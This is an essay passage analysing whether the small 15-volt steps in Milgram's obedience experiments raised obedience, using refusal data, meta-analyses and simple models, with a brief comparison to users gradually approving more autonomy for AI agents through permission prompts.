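# Small steps in Milgram's obedience experiments, and what they say about approving AI autonomy

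## What did Milgram's participants do, and in what steps?

Stanley Milgram, a social psychologist, ran his obedience experiments at Yale University from August 1961 to May 1962. In each session, a man in a technician's coat told a volunteer to give another person an electric shock for each mistake in a memory test. The shocks started at 15 volts and rose by 15 volts with each further mistake, up to a last switch at 450. The shocks were fake and the person who seemed to receive them was an actor, but Milgram hid this from the volunteers. In the best-known versions, about two thirds of the volunteers went to the last switch.

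Milgram, who had the Holocaust in mind, wanted to see how far ordinary people would go in hurting someone on the orders of an authority. Volunteers at Yale were first told to give a stranger a shock labeled slight on the machine, and the demand then rose to 450 volts in 29 small increases. This is graduated escalation, which means reaching a large demand through many small increases instead of making it at once. Milgram's design left open how much of the obedience came from asking in this way.

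### One session in order

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first official version of the experiment. Milgram used a newspaper advertisement and letters to recruit 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and nearby towns for what he presented as a study of memory and learning. They included postal clerks, school teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each man received $4.50 and was told that the money was his for turning up, no matter what happened afterwards, so he could leave without losing it.

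At the laboratory the volunteer met two men. One was a 31-year-old biology teacher playing the experimenter, who wore a gray coat and kept a stern, impassive manner. The other was a 47-year-old accountant whom Milgram had trained to pose as a second volunteer. Most observers found him mild-mannered and likable. The experimenter said that science knew very little about how punishment affects learning, and had the volunteer and the accountant draw slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips read "Teacher", so the real volunteer always became the teacher and the accountant the learner.

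The teacher then watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room and fix an electrode to his wrist, with paste "to avoid blisters and burns". When the learner asked about the shocks, the experimenter answered that they could be extremely painful but caused "no permanent tissue damage".

Back in the main room, the teacher sat down in front of the shock generator. It had a row of 30 lever switches, from 15 to 450 volts, each with its voltage printed beside it. These 30 switches, pressed in order, make up the shock series. Each group of four had a label, from Slight Shock on the left, through Moderate, Strong, Very Strong, Intense and Extreme Intensity Shock, to Danger: Severe Shock. The last two switches were labelled only XXX. Pressing a switch lit a red lamp, set off a buzz and moved the needle of a voltmeter. To make the machine believable, the experimenter gave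 the teacher a sample shock of 45 volts from the third switch. Gibson (2019) points out in *The Obedience Experiments* that this was the only real shock in the procedure.

In the memory test, the teacher read out a list of word pairs, then the first word of each pair with four possible partners, and the learner pressed one of four buttons to answer. The teacher moved on after a right answer, but after a wrong one he had to announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct word. Milgram's "key command" was to "move one level higher" at each wrong answer. The learner gave about three wrong answers to every right one, on a fixed schedule, so the voltage never stayed the same for long.

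Every teacher first did a practice round of ten words. The learner missed seven of them, so the teacher pressed the first seven switches, up to 105 volts, which was nearly a quarter of the panel. Milgram began counting only in the main session, which started again from 15 volts.

### The learner's protests

Up to this point the 1963 version and its successors were much the same, but they differed in what the teacher heard from the next room. In the 1963 version, which the literature calls the remote version, he heard nothing until 300 volts, when the learner pounded on the wall. Milgram added the pounding because nearly everybody went to the end in pilot sessions without any sound from the learner, which left him with no spread of behaviour to measure (Russell, 2010, *Looking back*).

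Experiment 5 was Milgram's later standard version. It kept the panel and the 15-volt steps, but the learner mentioned heart trouble while the experimenter was attaching the electrode, and he made scripted protests aloud during the test. The table compares the two versions. The spoken lines for Experiment 5 follow a summary of Milgram's 1974 book from the textbook publisher Macmillan.

| Shock | Label on the panel | Remote version | Experiment 5 |
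|---|---|---|---|
| 75 volts | Moderate | nothing | a first grunt |
| 120 volts | Moderate | nothing | shouts that it really hurts |
| 150 volts | Strong | nothing | says his heart is bothering him, refuses to go on and demands to be let out |
| 210 volts | Very Strong | nothing | says he has had enough and wants out |
| 270 volts | Intense | nothing | screams and demands release |
| 300 volts | Intense | pounds on the wall; answers stop | screams and refuses to answer any more |
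| 315 volts | Extreme Intensity | pounds again | screams and says he is no longer part of the experiment |
| 330 volts | Extreme Intensity | silence | a long scream, then a hysterical demand for release |
| 345 to 450 volts | Extreme Intensity to XXX | silence | silence |

At the tenth switch, 150 volts, the learner first explicitly withdraws his consent. In the remote version, he never speaks.

Once the learner stopped answering, the teacher usually asked the experimenter what to do. The experimenter told him to wait a few seconds, count the silence as a wrong answer and go up a level. From then on the shocks no longer depended on anything the learner did, and the teacher was expected to keep raising them even though the learner might be unconscious.

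### The prods and the end of a session

When a teacher hesitated or said he wanted to stop, the experimenter was supposed to use four scripted prods in a fixed order. He began with "Please continue" or "Please go on". If that failed, he said "The experiment requires that you continue". The third prod called it "absolutely essential" to continue, and if the teacher still held out, the experimenter used the fourth, "You have no other choice, you must go on". He started again from the first prod at each new hesitation. He also had two stock replies. If a teacher asked about injury, he repeated that there was no permanent tissue damage. If a teacher said that the learner wanted to stop, he replied that they had to go on whether the learner liked it or not. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) note in *Meta-Milgram* that tape recordings show the experimenter often went beyond this script.

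A session ended when the teacher still refused after the fourth prod, or when he had given the 450-volt shock three times and the experimenter called a halt. Milgram scored each man by his break-off point, the last shock he gave before refusing to go on. A man who reached the end counted as obedient even if he had argued throughout.

### Results and forecasts

In the remote version, 26 of the 40 men went to 450 volts, and the other 14 stopped between 300 and 375. The count was the same in Experiment 5, in which the learner screamed and complained of heart trouble, and it is the source of the familiar figure of 65 per cent.

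Few of these men stayed calm as they increased the shocks. Milgram saw them sweat, tremble, stutter and dig their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of the 40 in the remote version had fits of nervous laughter. One observer described a poised businessman who became a "twitching, stuttering wreck" within 20 minutes. The man muttered that they should stop, but he obeyed to the end.

Almost nobody had predicted this. Milgram gave 14 Yale seniors, all psychology majors, a detailed description of the procedure and asked them how 100 Americans of various occupations would behave in it. Their estimates of how many would reach 450 volts ranged from 0 to 3 per cent, with a mean of 1.2. His colleagues thought that few if any would go beyond the shocks labelled Very Strong Shock, which end at 240 volts. Milgram reports in *The Perils of Obedience* that psychiatrists expected most people to quit by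 150 volts, 4 per cent to reach 300, and about one in a thousand to reach 450.

The small steps are only one possible explanation for this gap. A forecaster imagines going straight to 450 volts, while the teacher gets there from 435. But the students had a description of the whole procedure, presumably including the steps, and they could have made the same error by underrating the experimenter's influence or the awkwardness of walking out. Milgram suspected that they were too remote from the situation to judge it. Remoteness may not fully explain the error either, since people who knew the procedure well and watched through one-way mirrors also underestimated the obedience.

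### One rate among many

The 65 per cent figure comes from particular versions of the experiment. Haslam and colleagues count 23 versions, with 780 participants in all. In 21 of them, going to 450 volts meant obeying the experimenter, and 43.6 per cent of participants in those versions did so. In the other two, the experimenter's role was reversed, and continuing meant defying him. The rates varied widely between versions, as the selection from their count shows. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the learner protested aloud from the next room and the experimenter stood by.

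| What Milgram changed | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person pressed the switches; the participant only read the words | 37 of 40 |
| Learner only pounded on the wall (remote version) | 26 of 40 |
| Learner mentioned heart trouble (Experiment 5) | 26 of 40 |
| All participants were women | 26 of 40 |
| Shabby office in Bridgeport instead of Yale | 19 of 40 |
| Learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 |
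| Teacher had to hold the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter left and could be reached only by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers, both actors, refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Learner was a friend or relative of the teacher | 3 of 20 |
| Teacher chose the shock level himself | 1 of 40 |

Most versions had 40 participants and some had 20, so a difference of a few people between two rows means little. But with the same panel and the same voltages, nearly everybody went to the end in some versions and nearly nobody did in others. Small steps cannot have been enough by themselves to keep people going, since 36 of 40 participants refused before the end in the version where two others refused beside them.

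### A visible panel and a man in the room

Two features of the procedure matter for any comparison with other kinds of escalation.

The teacher could see from the start where the series led, because all 30 switches lay in front of him, labelled and marked with their voltages. Milgram noted that in the remote version, when the first pounding came, the teacher could see that he had gone through only two thirds of the levels and that the conflict was likely to get worse. One participant, whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi, ran out of word pairs at 270 volts and was evidently relieved. When the experimenter told him to start the words again, Prozi asked whether he really had to keep going up the scale and said, "I'm not going to give him 450 volts." He then gave it three times, after the experimenter had assured him that the responsibility was not his. The small steps did not work on Prozi by hiding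 where they led, though he is only one man and, by Milgram's own account, a more dramatic case than most.

The second feature is that teachers were ordered to take every step, and in nearly all versions the person giving the orders was in the room. Teachers were told at the start to go up one level for each mistake, and were prodded to continue whenever they wavered. When Milgram instead let teachers choose any level for each of 30 shocks, they barely climbed. The average was below 60 volts, and 38 of the 40 never went past 150.

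Milgram writes in *Obedience to Authority* (1974) that no one ever refused at the outset. He did not find this extraordinary, since people had come to help and the learner seemed willing. Social psychologists call this situation foot-in-the-door, meaning that people who have granted a small request are more likely to grant a larger one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic study of it in 1966, a few years after the Yale sessions.

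While planning the experiments, Milgram asked in a research proposal of January 1961 whether someone who wanted the most obedience should tell people the worst at the outset, or whether compliance was "best extracted piecemeal". Russell, who found the question in Milgram's papers at Yale, also traced how the shock machine grew during design and construction from 9 switches to 10, then 12, then 30. He infers that Milgram had chosen the piecemeal approach. He may be right, though more switches also make a finer measuring scale. The experimenter never opened with a demand for a high shock, or climbed in fewer and larger steps, in any of the 23 versions, so we cannot tell from the original results whether the small steps increased obedience.

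People who use AI systems also face a series of small requests. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, may show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. A user who has said yes many times may let the agent skip the prompt for one kind of action, and later for another. Each of these decisions adds a little to AI autonomy, meaning how much an AI system may do without a person approving each action. Together they could give the agent more autonomy than the user would have accepted on the first day. Milgram's experiments give reason to expect this only if the small steps caused part of the obedience at Yale, and if the same would hold when a person approves a machine's request instead of following a man's orders.

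## Why might small steps carry people further than one large step?

Psychologists have proposed several ways the small steps could have raised obedience at Yale. Some depend on the steps being small, while others depend only on the teacher having already given some shocks.

Psychologist Steven Gilbert gave three possible reasons in *Another look at the Milgram obedience studies* (1981). The shock series began harmlessly, so the teacher was already complying before he understood what the task would become. The voltage then rose so evenly that no shock differed enough from the one before to justify acting differently. Each shock also made the teacher more likely to give the next, as in the foot-in-the-door effect.

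### A harmless start and no obvious place to stop

The harmless start probably helps explain why no one refused at the outset. But it can't explain much of what happened later, because by then the teachers had a fair idea of what they were doing. Milgram made them announce each voltage to keep reminding them that the shocks were getting stronger. When he asked them afterwards how painful the last few shocks had been, their average answer was 13.42 on a scale that ended at 14, "extremely painful". If they meant those answers, the gradual rise had not made the strong shocks seem mild.

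Because the shocks rise in even 15-volt steps, a teacher who wants to stop at 195 volts needs a reason that did not already apply at 180. If 195 is wrong, then 180 was probably wrong too, and he gave that shock a minute ago. A sudden large jump in voltage would give him such a reason, and so would a new reaction from the learner.

In *Alive and well after all these years*, the psychologist Jerry Burger (2011) recounts Gilbert's observation that participants were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. As Burger reads Gilbert's argument, earlier steps had only increased the shock, but the protest changed the kind of thing the experimenter was asking for, and this allowed some people to stop. The pattern fits Gilbert's account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which people stop when they hear that someone wants to be released.

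In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram argued that a teacher who has given several painful shocks wants to justify them to himself, and that one way to do so is to go to the end. Breaking off would mean admitting that "everything I have done to this point is bad", while going on lets him keep believing that it was all right. Milgram added that after the opening instructions the experimenter never ordered a new act, but only told the teacher to keep doing what he was doing. The four prods support this, since they all tell the teacher to continue or go on and none mentions a shock. Milgram saw this as one of the forces that hold a person in the agentic state, his term for seeing oneself as the instrument of another's wishes, but the argument doesn't depend on that theory.

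*Rationalizing the Past* (Eyster, 2002) gives an economic model of the same motive, in which a person dislikes knowing that he should have chosen differently and so picks present actions that make his past ones look right. If having done more in the past makes it more worthwhile to do more now, someone who did too much will keep doing too much, which is the sunk-cost effect, and someone who did too little will keep doing too little. In Milgram's experiment, the earlier shocks served a purpose only if the experiment produced a result. So a teacher who had given 20 of them had a reason to finish, and one who had stopped early had a reason to stand by his refusal.

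Neither version of this argument depends on the steps being small. If the experimenter had talked a teacher into starting at 300 volts, he would have had at least as much to justify. Small steps matter here mainly because they get people to give the first shocks at all. They also leave the teacher with no shock he can single out as different from the ones before it.

### How strong is foot-in-the-door?

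Burger also thinks that pressing one switch made the next easier to press, for two reasons. People like to be consistent, and they learn what sort of person they are partly by watching their own actions, which psychologists call self-perception. After ten shocks, a teacher may have come to see himself as someone who follows the experimenter's instructions despite the learner's protests.

Researchers have run hundreds of foot-in-the-door experiments, and the average effect is fairly small. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the studies available at the time and found a correlation of .17 even under the best conditions. If two groups were the same size and half of all the people granted the large request, a correlation of .17 would mean that 58.5 per cent of those who first got a small request said yes, against 41.5 per cent of the others.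 The technique worked only for prosocial requests, meaning requests to help a good cause. The delay between the two requests made no difference, but offering an incentive with the first one did.

In a newer analysis, *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) looked separately at good and bad acts. They collected experiments in which people did, recalled or imagined something moral or immoral and then had a chance to act again. In foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests, such as promoting a blood drive and then giving blood, the first request raised compliance with the second by 0.44 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59). But in the 132 results that began with a bad act, from 14,443 participants, they found no reliable tendency to behave worse afterwards under any conditions. If anything, people made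 up for what they had done, as good behaviour was 0.27 standard deviations higher in the studies that measured it after a bad act.

This makes it harder to explain Milgram's results by the foot-in-the-door effect. Most of the research on that effect concerns harmless requests, like filling in a questionnaire or supporting a charity, where the larger request is just a larger favour, whereas another electric shock appears to harm the learner. The studies of bad acts are also a poor match for the shock series, because they usually involve a single act and no authority who insists that the person carry on. They weaken the analogy, but we can't learn much from them about someone who has reached the 20th switch.

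Self-perception theory also has problems. It holds that people who agree to a small request change their view of themselves, and comply with a larger one for that reason. According to *People in a freezer* (Dolinski, 2009), most attempts to show this have failed, though Dolinski knew of one success. The theory also predicts that a more demanding first request should have a stronger effect, but *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reports no such pattern.

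Dolinski then asked how many requests people get in ordinary life. Twelve students kept diaries for four days and recorded about nine requests a day, granting 76 per cent of them. Another twelve, who reported by text message, had about twelve a day and granted 62 per cent. If every yes or no changed how people saw themselves, their self-image would change several times a day. Dolinski says experimenters who rely on self-perception treat their participants as if nothing happened to them in the days between two requests.

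That objection has less force in Milgram's laboratory, where the requests came one after another within an hour. Dolinski also reports a more damaging finding, that foot-in-the-door works less well when researchers pay people for the first request, presumably because people can attribute their agreement to the money. A teacher at Yale had an even better explanation for pressing a switch, since a man in a gray coat had told him to, so he shouldn't have learned much about his own character from doing it. If the early shocks did make the later ones more likely, Milgram's point about justifying the early ones seems the better guess as to why.

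Grzyb and Doliński (2017), in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, call Gilbert's idea a "multiple foot-in-the-door", in which each switch is a new and slightly larger request. They find the idea useful but say nobody had yet demonstrated it empirically for Milgram's procedure.

### What else kept people going

Small increments are one of four features of the procedure that Burger thinks made it hard not to go along. The others are missing responsibility, a novel situation and a lack of time, and he doesn't claim the list is complete.

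A teacher could tell himself that any harm was the fault of the experimenter, or of Yale, and the experimenter accepted responsibility if asked, as he did with Prozi. Burger and his colleagues found some evidence that this mattered. They searched transcripts of his partial replication, which stopped at the 150-volt point, for remarks in which people seemed to feel responsible for the learner. Two thirds of those who quit early had made at least one such remark, compared with 12.2 per cent of those who followed the instructions throughout. It's hard to know whether feeling responsible led people to quit, because those who had already decided to quit may have talked about responsibility to explain themselves.

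The teachers had also never been in a situation like this, so they didn't know how people normally behaved in it. The experimenter was the only person in the room who seemed to know, and he acted as if nothing was wrong. The teachers may have followed him more as an expert than as a boss.

The teacher had little time to think about any of this. He had to run the memory test and work the machine "at a brisk pace", and the experimenter prodded him if he paused. Burger only realised how hard the job was when he and his team began to practise it. He guesses that significantly fewer people would have continued if the experimenter had given them a few minutes to decide after the first protest.

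The rush and the small steps probably worked together. A busy person can easily notice that the next shock is only a little stronger than the last, but needs a moment's thought to see how far he has come since the first. With a long pause before each switch, participants might have had a chance to reconsider at each of the 30 steps.

### Three rules for stopping

It helps to ask what a teacher compares the next shock with. Here are three simple rules he might follow:

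- **Fixed limit:** he stops when the next shock would pass a certain voltage.
- **Largest increase:** he stops when the next shock exceeds the last one by more than a certain amount.
- **New information:** he stops when he learns something that changes his mind, such as that the learner wants to be let out.

Suppose Milgram had built a second machine with only three switches, at 150, 300 and 450 volts, and kept everything else the same. The table compares three imaginary teachers on the two machines.

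| Teacher's rule | 30 steps of 15 volts | 3 steps of 150 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Won't go above 200 volts | Stops after 195 volts | Stops after 150 volts |
| Accepts increases of up to 50 volts | Goes to 450 volts | Refuses the first shock |
| Stops when the learner demands release, at 150 volts | Stops after 150 volts | Stops after 150 volts |

Only the teacher who judges the increase finishes on the small-step machine and refuses on the large-step one. The man with the 200-volt limit stops on both, and his last shock differs by 45 volts only because the large-step machine has fewer switches. The man who waits for the learner's demand also quits on both, after the tenth shock on the small-step machine and after the first on the other. The example simplifies his case, because an opening shock of 150 volts might itself convince him that something is wrong with the experiment, and then the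 size of the step would matter to him too.

*Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), by the economist George Akerlof, builds a model around the largest-increase rule. In the model, a person notices how far each action departs from his previous one, and he finds disobeying unpleasant in itself. As long as each departure is small, it bothers him less than refusing would, so he obeys, and a leader who chooses the steps well can take him a very long way. Each decision in the model brings only a small loss, but the losses add up. Akerlof suggests constant contradictory information as one safeguard. The learner in Experiment 5 supplied plenty of it, yet obedience was no lower than in the remote version.

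Foot-in-the-door and Milgram's argument about justification both depend on the claim that a teacher's limit moves. He may start out firmly intending never to go above 200 volts, but if each shock he gives raises that limit a little, then in practice he is comparing the next shock with the last one. The disagreement over small steps is largely about whether this happens, because if people's limits stay fixed, the experimenter gains nothing by asking in small steps.

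### How small a refusal rate is enough

Suppose that the refusal rate, meaning the share of people who refuse among those who reach a step, had been the same at all 30 steps. Call it r. The share of people who finish is then (1 − r) multiplied by itself 30 times. For 65 per cent to finish,

(1 − r)³⁰ = 0.65, so r = 1 − 0.65^(1/30) ≈ 0.014.

If about 1.4 per cent of the remaining participants refused at each of the 30 steps, about 65 per cent would continue to the end, which is Milgram's familiar figure. This illustrates how small rates add up, but the real refusal rates need not have been equal.

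By the same arithmetic, small steps have a disadvantage for someone who wants obedience, because 30 steps give people 30 chances to refuse. If only 1.4 per cent refused at each 150-volt step, nearly 96 per cent would finish on the three-switch machine. For completion to fall to 65 per cent, 13.4 per cent would have to refuse at each of the three steps, or 35 per cent at a single step straight to 450 volts. So small steps raise obedience only if the refusal rate rises at least roughly in proportion to the size of the step, which it may well do. Burger guesses that few people, if any, would have pressed the 450-volt switch first, which would put refusals far above 35 per cent, but checking that would take an experiment.

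Each rule also implies something about where refusals should fall:

- **Equal refusal rate at every step:** refusals would be spread along the whole panel. Of 14 refusals, about eight would come in the first 15 steps and six in the rest, because fewer people are left to refuse later on.
- **Fixed limit:** refusals would fall wherever people's limits happen to lie, and would stay there if Milgram changed what the learner said.
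- **Largest increase:** anyone who accepts a rise of 15 volts once should accept it every time, so people would either refuse at the start or go to the end. If they judge the increase as a proportion, the steps get easier, since going from 15 to 30 volts doubles the shock and going from 435 to 450 adds about 3 per cent.
- **New information:** refusals would bunch where the learner does something new, and would move if his protests moved.

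If people also feel more committed with every shock, as Milgram argued, the refusal rate should fall during a session unless the learner's protests push it back up.

The results of the remote version rule out an equal chance of stopping at every step, because nobody stopped before 300 volts. If each man had a 1.4 per cent chance of stopping at each step, the chance that all 40 would get through the first 20 switches would be about one in 100,000.

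The other possibilities are harder to separate, because more than one can apply to the same teacher. Small increases might carry him along until the learner's protest gives him a reason to stop, which is close to what Gilbert had in mind. He would then refuse at the same switch as a teacher who ignored the size of the steps and only listened to the learner. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to change the size of the steps.

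## At which steps did people refuse?

Milgram recorded where on the panel each participant stopped, and his figures show that refusals tended to cluster just after the learner did something new.

### The remote version, step by step

Milgram listed the last shock that each of the 40 men gave in the remote version. The table shows the refusal rate at each step, calculated from his list. A man whose last shock was 300 volts counts as refusing the next one, 315 volts.

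| Next shock | What the learner had just done | Men who reached this step | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 300 volts | answered without a sound | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 315 volts | pounded on the wall and stopped answering | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 330 volts | pounded again | 35 | 4 | 11.4% |
| 345 volts | nothing | 31 | 2 | 6.5% |
| 360 volts | nothing | 29 | 1 | 3.4% |
| 375 volts | nothing | 28 | 1 | 3.6% |
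| 390 volts | nothing | 27 | 1 | 3.7% |
| 405 to 450 volts | nothing | 26 | 0 | 0% |

The 40 men gave a total of 800 shocks before anyone refused. Nine of the 14 refusals came at the two steps after the pounding, and the other five came over the next four steps. Nobody who gave the 390-volt shock refused a later one.

The five men who refused at 315 volts might have been reacting to the label, because that was the first switch marked Extreme Intensity Shock. But nobody refused at the four earlier changes of label, and only one of the 28 men who reached 375 volts refused there, where the label changed to Danger: Severe Shock. Milgram also printed what two men said when they refused, and both mentioned the noise from the next room.

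When the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts, he also stopped answering. Milgram thought that until then the teacher could take the answers as a sign that the learner was still willing to "play the game". The experimenter also changed the task by telling the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. We can't tell from these 40 sessions which of the three changes mattered most. Any of them could have been the kind of break that, in Gilbert's view, people need in order to stop.

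### The 150-volt point

In Experiment 5, where the learner demanded to be let out at 150 volts, some people refused much earlier than anyone had in the remote version. *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies* (Jarrett, 2011) reports that 82.5 per cent of participants went past 150 volts, and 79 per cent of those reached the end. These percentages correspond to 33 of 40 people and 26 of 33, so seven people gave their last shock at or before 150 volts and another seven stopped later.

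These totals don't show that refusals clustered. If 1.4 per cent of the remaining participants had refused at each step, about six people would have stopped by 150 volts and about eight later, which is almost what happened. To tell whether refusals clustered, we need to know how many people refused at each switch.

The psychologist Dominic Packer did a meta-analysis of eight of Milgram's experiments, *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2008). In all eight, participants were most likely to refuse at 150 volts. The remote version can't have been one of them, since nobody in it stopped at 150 volts.

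Packer also compared the eight experiments and found that where fewer people went to 450 volts, more had refused at 150. He found no such link for any other switch. Part of the link is automatic, because a person who stops at 150 volts can't also reach 450, but this is true of the other switches too and doesn't explain why only 150 stood out. The finding is still tentative, because there were only eight experiments and few people refused at most of the other switches, which leaves little variation to compare.

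In the remote version, the learner did not protest at 150 volts, and all 40 men continued past that point. In Experiment 5, seven of 40 men had stopped by then, although the voltage and the label were the same. If the difference between the two versions had no effect on early refusals, the chance that all seven refusals would fall in Experiment 5 is about 1 in 170. This counts against a fixed limit in volts, because the refusals came at different points when Milgram changed the timing of the protests.

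The psychiatrists who had expected most people to quit by 150 volts picked a point where refusals were common, but they badly overestimated how many people would refuse there.

### A demand for release or a cry of pain?

In Experiment 5, the learner showed pain well before 150 volts and increasing pain afterwards. If his pain had made people stop, refusals should have become more common as it got worse, but Packer found no such association. He suggests that the people who refused believed the learner's right to end the experiment overrode the experimenter's orders.

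One participant Milgram describes, a professor of Old Testament, balked after giving 150 volts. In his version of the experiment, the learner sat in the same room. When the experimenter pressed him to go on, he replied that if the learner didn't want to continue, he was taking his orders from the learner. Milgram remarked that this was more a change in whom the man obeyed than an act of disobedience.

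Remarks people made during Burger's partial replication give Packer some support. Jarrett reports that those who voiced concern about the learner's wellbeing needed more prompting but were just as likely as the others to go on to the crucial shock. So people could worry a good deal about the learner and still continue. However, what people say aloud is a rough guide to how much they worry, and some may have voiced concern to ease their conscience while they carried on.

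In Experiment 5, the learner first complained about his heart when he demanded to be let out, so a teacher who stopped there may have been afraid of killing him. That fear can't be the whole explanation, because in some of Milgram's other versions the learner made the same demand at 150 volts without mentioning a heart condition. But even in those versions, his shouts to be let out also showed how badly he was suffering.

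One version of Milgram's experiment came close to testing whether people stop because they think the learner has a right to leave. The learner hesitated over the release form and said he would take part only if they let him out when he asked. The experimenter grunted in apparent agreement. At 150 volts the learner asked to be let out and, as usual, the experimenter told the teacher to go on. If the right to leave were the reason people stop, many more should have stopped here, where the learner had made it a condition. Sixteen of the 40 went to the end, compared with 20 of 40 in the version Milgram used as a control. A gap of four people could easily be chance, and Milgram concluded that the agreement had made little difference.

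About a quarter of those who refused in that version did give the learner's condition as a reason. Perhaps most people who cared about his right to leave already took it for granted, so stating it made no difference. Packer's explanation could then still be right, but it would be harder to test. His finding about where people refused is better supported than his explanation for it.

### People who resisted early

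Participants who refused had usually argued with the experimenter first, and how early they began arguing mattered. *Milgram's Unpublished Obedience Variation and its Historical Relevance* (Rochat and Blass, 2014) examined the last version Milgram ran, in May 1962, for which participants brought a friend to the laboratory. Participants who questioned the procedure before giving an eleventh shock went on to refuse. The tenth shock is the 150-volt one, so this group includes those who began to object by the time of the learner's demand. In 1995, François Rochat and Andre Modigliani had similarly reported, from recordings of other sessions, that the earlier people began to resist, the more likely they were to refuse.

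The pattern is less impressive in the friend version because 17 of the 20 people who had to shock a friend or relative refused at some point, so almost any rule that predicted refusal would have done well. Rochat and Blass also found that people with a friend in the learner's chair gave fewer shocks whether they began to resist early or late.

Matthew Hollander (2015) counted participants' attempts to stop. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, 98 per cent of those who defied the experimenter had tried to stop at least once, compared with 19 per cent of those who completed the series. If half of all participants had finished, about 84 per cent of those who tried to stop would have succeeded.

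This suggests that participants who finished had usually never tried to leave, even when they were sweating and trembling. In some sessions, though, participants kept trying to quit and the experimenter got them to continue one step at a time.

Early resistance might make later resistance easier. A Macmillan psychology textbook describes French villagers who sheltered Jews during the Second World War and stayed defiant until it ended, helped in part by their own first acts of resistance. Similarly, a teacher who has said at 150 volts that the shocks are wrong has a position to defend at 165. But people who object early may simply be the ones who would have refused anyway. We can't tell which is true from the timing of their objections, and the same problem applies to the best-known figure about the 150-volt point.

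### Is 150 volts a point of no return?

Of the people who went past 150 volts in Experiment 5, 79 per cent went all the way. That figure alone doesn't show whether giving one more shock after the learner's demand committed them to the rest, since they may have continued for other reasons. Burger later used the figure to justify stopping his partial replication at 150 volts, and for that purpose it didn't matter why people who went on tended to finish.

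Suppose 40 teachers arrive at the laboratory and nothing they do there changes them. Twenty-six would never refuse, whatever the learner did. The other 14 would all refuse at some point, seven by 150 volts and seven later.

| | Would never refuse | Sure to refuse at some point | Total | Share who will finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 26 | 14 | 40 | 65% |
| Past 150 volts | 26 | 7 | 33 | 79% |
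| At 450 volts | 26 | 0 | 26 | 100% |

This reproduces the results of Experiment 5 exactly. At 150 volts, the share of the group who will finish rises from 65 to 79 per cent, but only because seven people who were going to refuse have left. This is a selection effect, meaning that the difference comes from who remains in the group rather than from anything that happened to them.

Of the 33 people who went past 150 volts, 79 per cent reached the end. If every participant had had the same 1.4 per cent chance of refusing at each step, the figure would still have been 76 per cent, or about one person fewer, because those who had passed 150 volts had fewer steps left in which to refuse.

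The falling refusal rate in the remote version has the same problem. It went from 12.5 per cent just after the first pounding to zero near the end, as we would expect if each shock made people more committed. But suppose again that 26 men would never refuse, and that each of the other 14 had a constant one in three chance of refusing at every step after the pounding began. We would then expect about 5, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 refusals at the first six of those steps. The actual numbers were 5, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The one in three chance was chosen to fit these numbers, so the match doesn't prove that there were two kinds of men, but it does show that the refusal rate can fall steeply without anyone becoming more committed.

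Sorting could also hide an effect of the learner's pain, which is a problem for Packer. The people most easily moved by screams may have quit before the learner began to scream at 270 volts. Refusals might then not rise as his pain increased, even if his pain had made many of those people quit.

Comparing the two versions gives a rough check on whether every shock adds to a person's commitment. If it does, fewer people should refuse after 20 shocks than after ten. In the remote version, a man had pressed 20 switches in the main session when the learner first protested by pounding on the wall, and five of 40 refused right after that. In Experiment 5, he had pressed only ten when the learner demanded to be let out at 150 volts, and seven of 40 had stopped by that point. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it is only two people, and pounding on a wall is a vaguer message than a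 demand for release.

The total number of refusals is more suggestive, because it was 14 of 40 in both versions even though the learner's spoken protests had made some refusals come ten or more switches earlier. We'd expect this if a certain share of people were inclined to refuse and were waiting for a good enough reason. The match could also be a coincidence, since a real difference of 15 percentage points could easily go unnoticed with groups of 40.

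Not everyone who continued at 150 volts went on to the end. Milgram describes an engineer, whom he calls Jan Rensaleer, who asked the experimenter what to do at the learner's first demand. He continued when the experimenter told him to, then broke off at 255 volts. Afterwards he said he had wanted to stop the first time the learner complained, and should have done so. Continuing at 150 volts may have made it harder for him to stop at 165, or he may just have needed a few more minutes to decide.

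The points at which people refused are evidence against a steady drift in which each shock is as easy to give as the last, whatever the learner does. But they don't show whether the size of the steps mattered, or whether giving the early shocks made anyone more willing to give the later ones. To find out, an experimenter would have to randomly assign some people to work up to a strong shock through the early ones and others to start with the same strong shock.

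## Does starting small raise obedience when it is tested?

*One Serious Shock Versus Gradated Series of Shocks*, a 2016 paper by the psychologists Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb, compared people who worked up to a strong shock with people who were asked to give one immediately. It is the most direct test of whether the small steps in Milgram's procedure raise obedience, and its results do not seem to show that they do.

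Grzyb and Doliński wrote a year later that the multiple foot-in-the-door had yet to be demonstrated, and cited their own 2016 test of it. That experiment therefore probably didn't find that people refuse more often when asked for a strong shock at once. Failing to demonstrate an effect doesn't show that there is none, so how much this result should count depends on how large an effect such an experiment could have missed.

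### How much could the test have missed?

The 2016 experiment used Burger's shortened procedure, which ends at the tenth switch, 150 volts. In the Wrocław laboratory, nearly everybody gets that far in the standard version, where the voltage rises in small steps. In the 2017 experiment, 17 of 20 people did. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) describes another experiment in which 36 of 40 did. Across these two experiments, about one person in nine did not reach 150 volts, so the small steps can only have raised obedience if a larger share would refuse 150 volts when asked for it at once.

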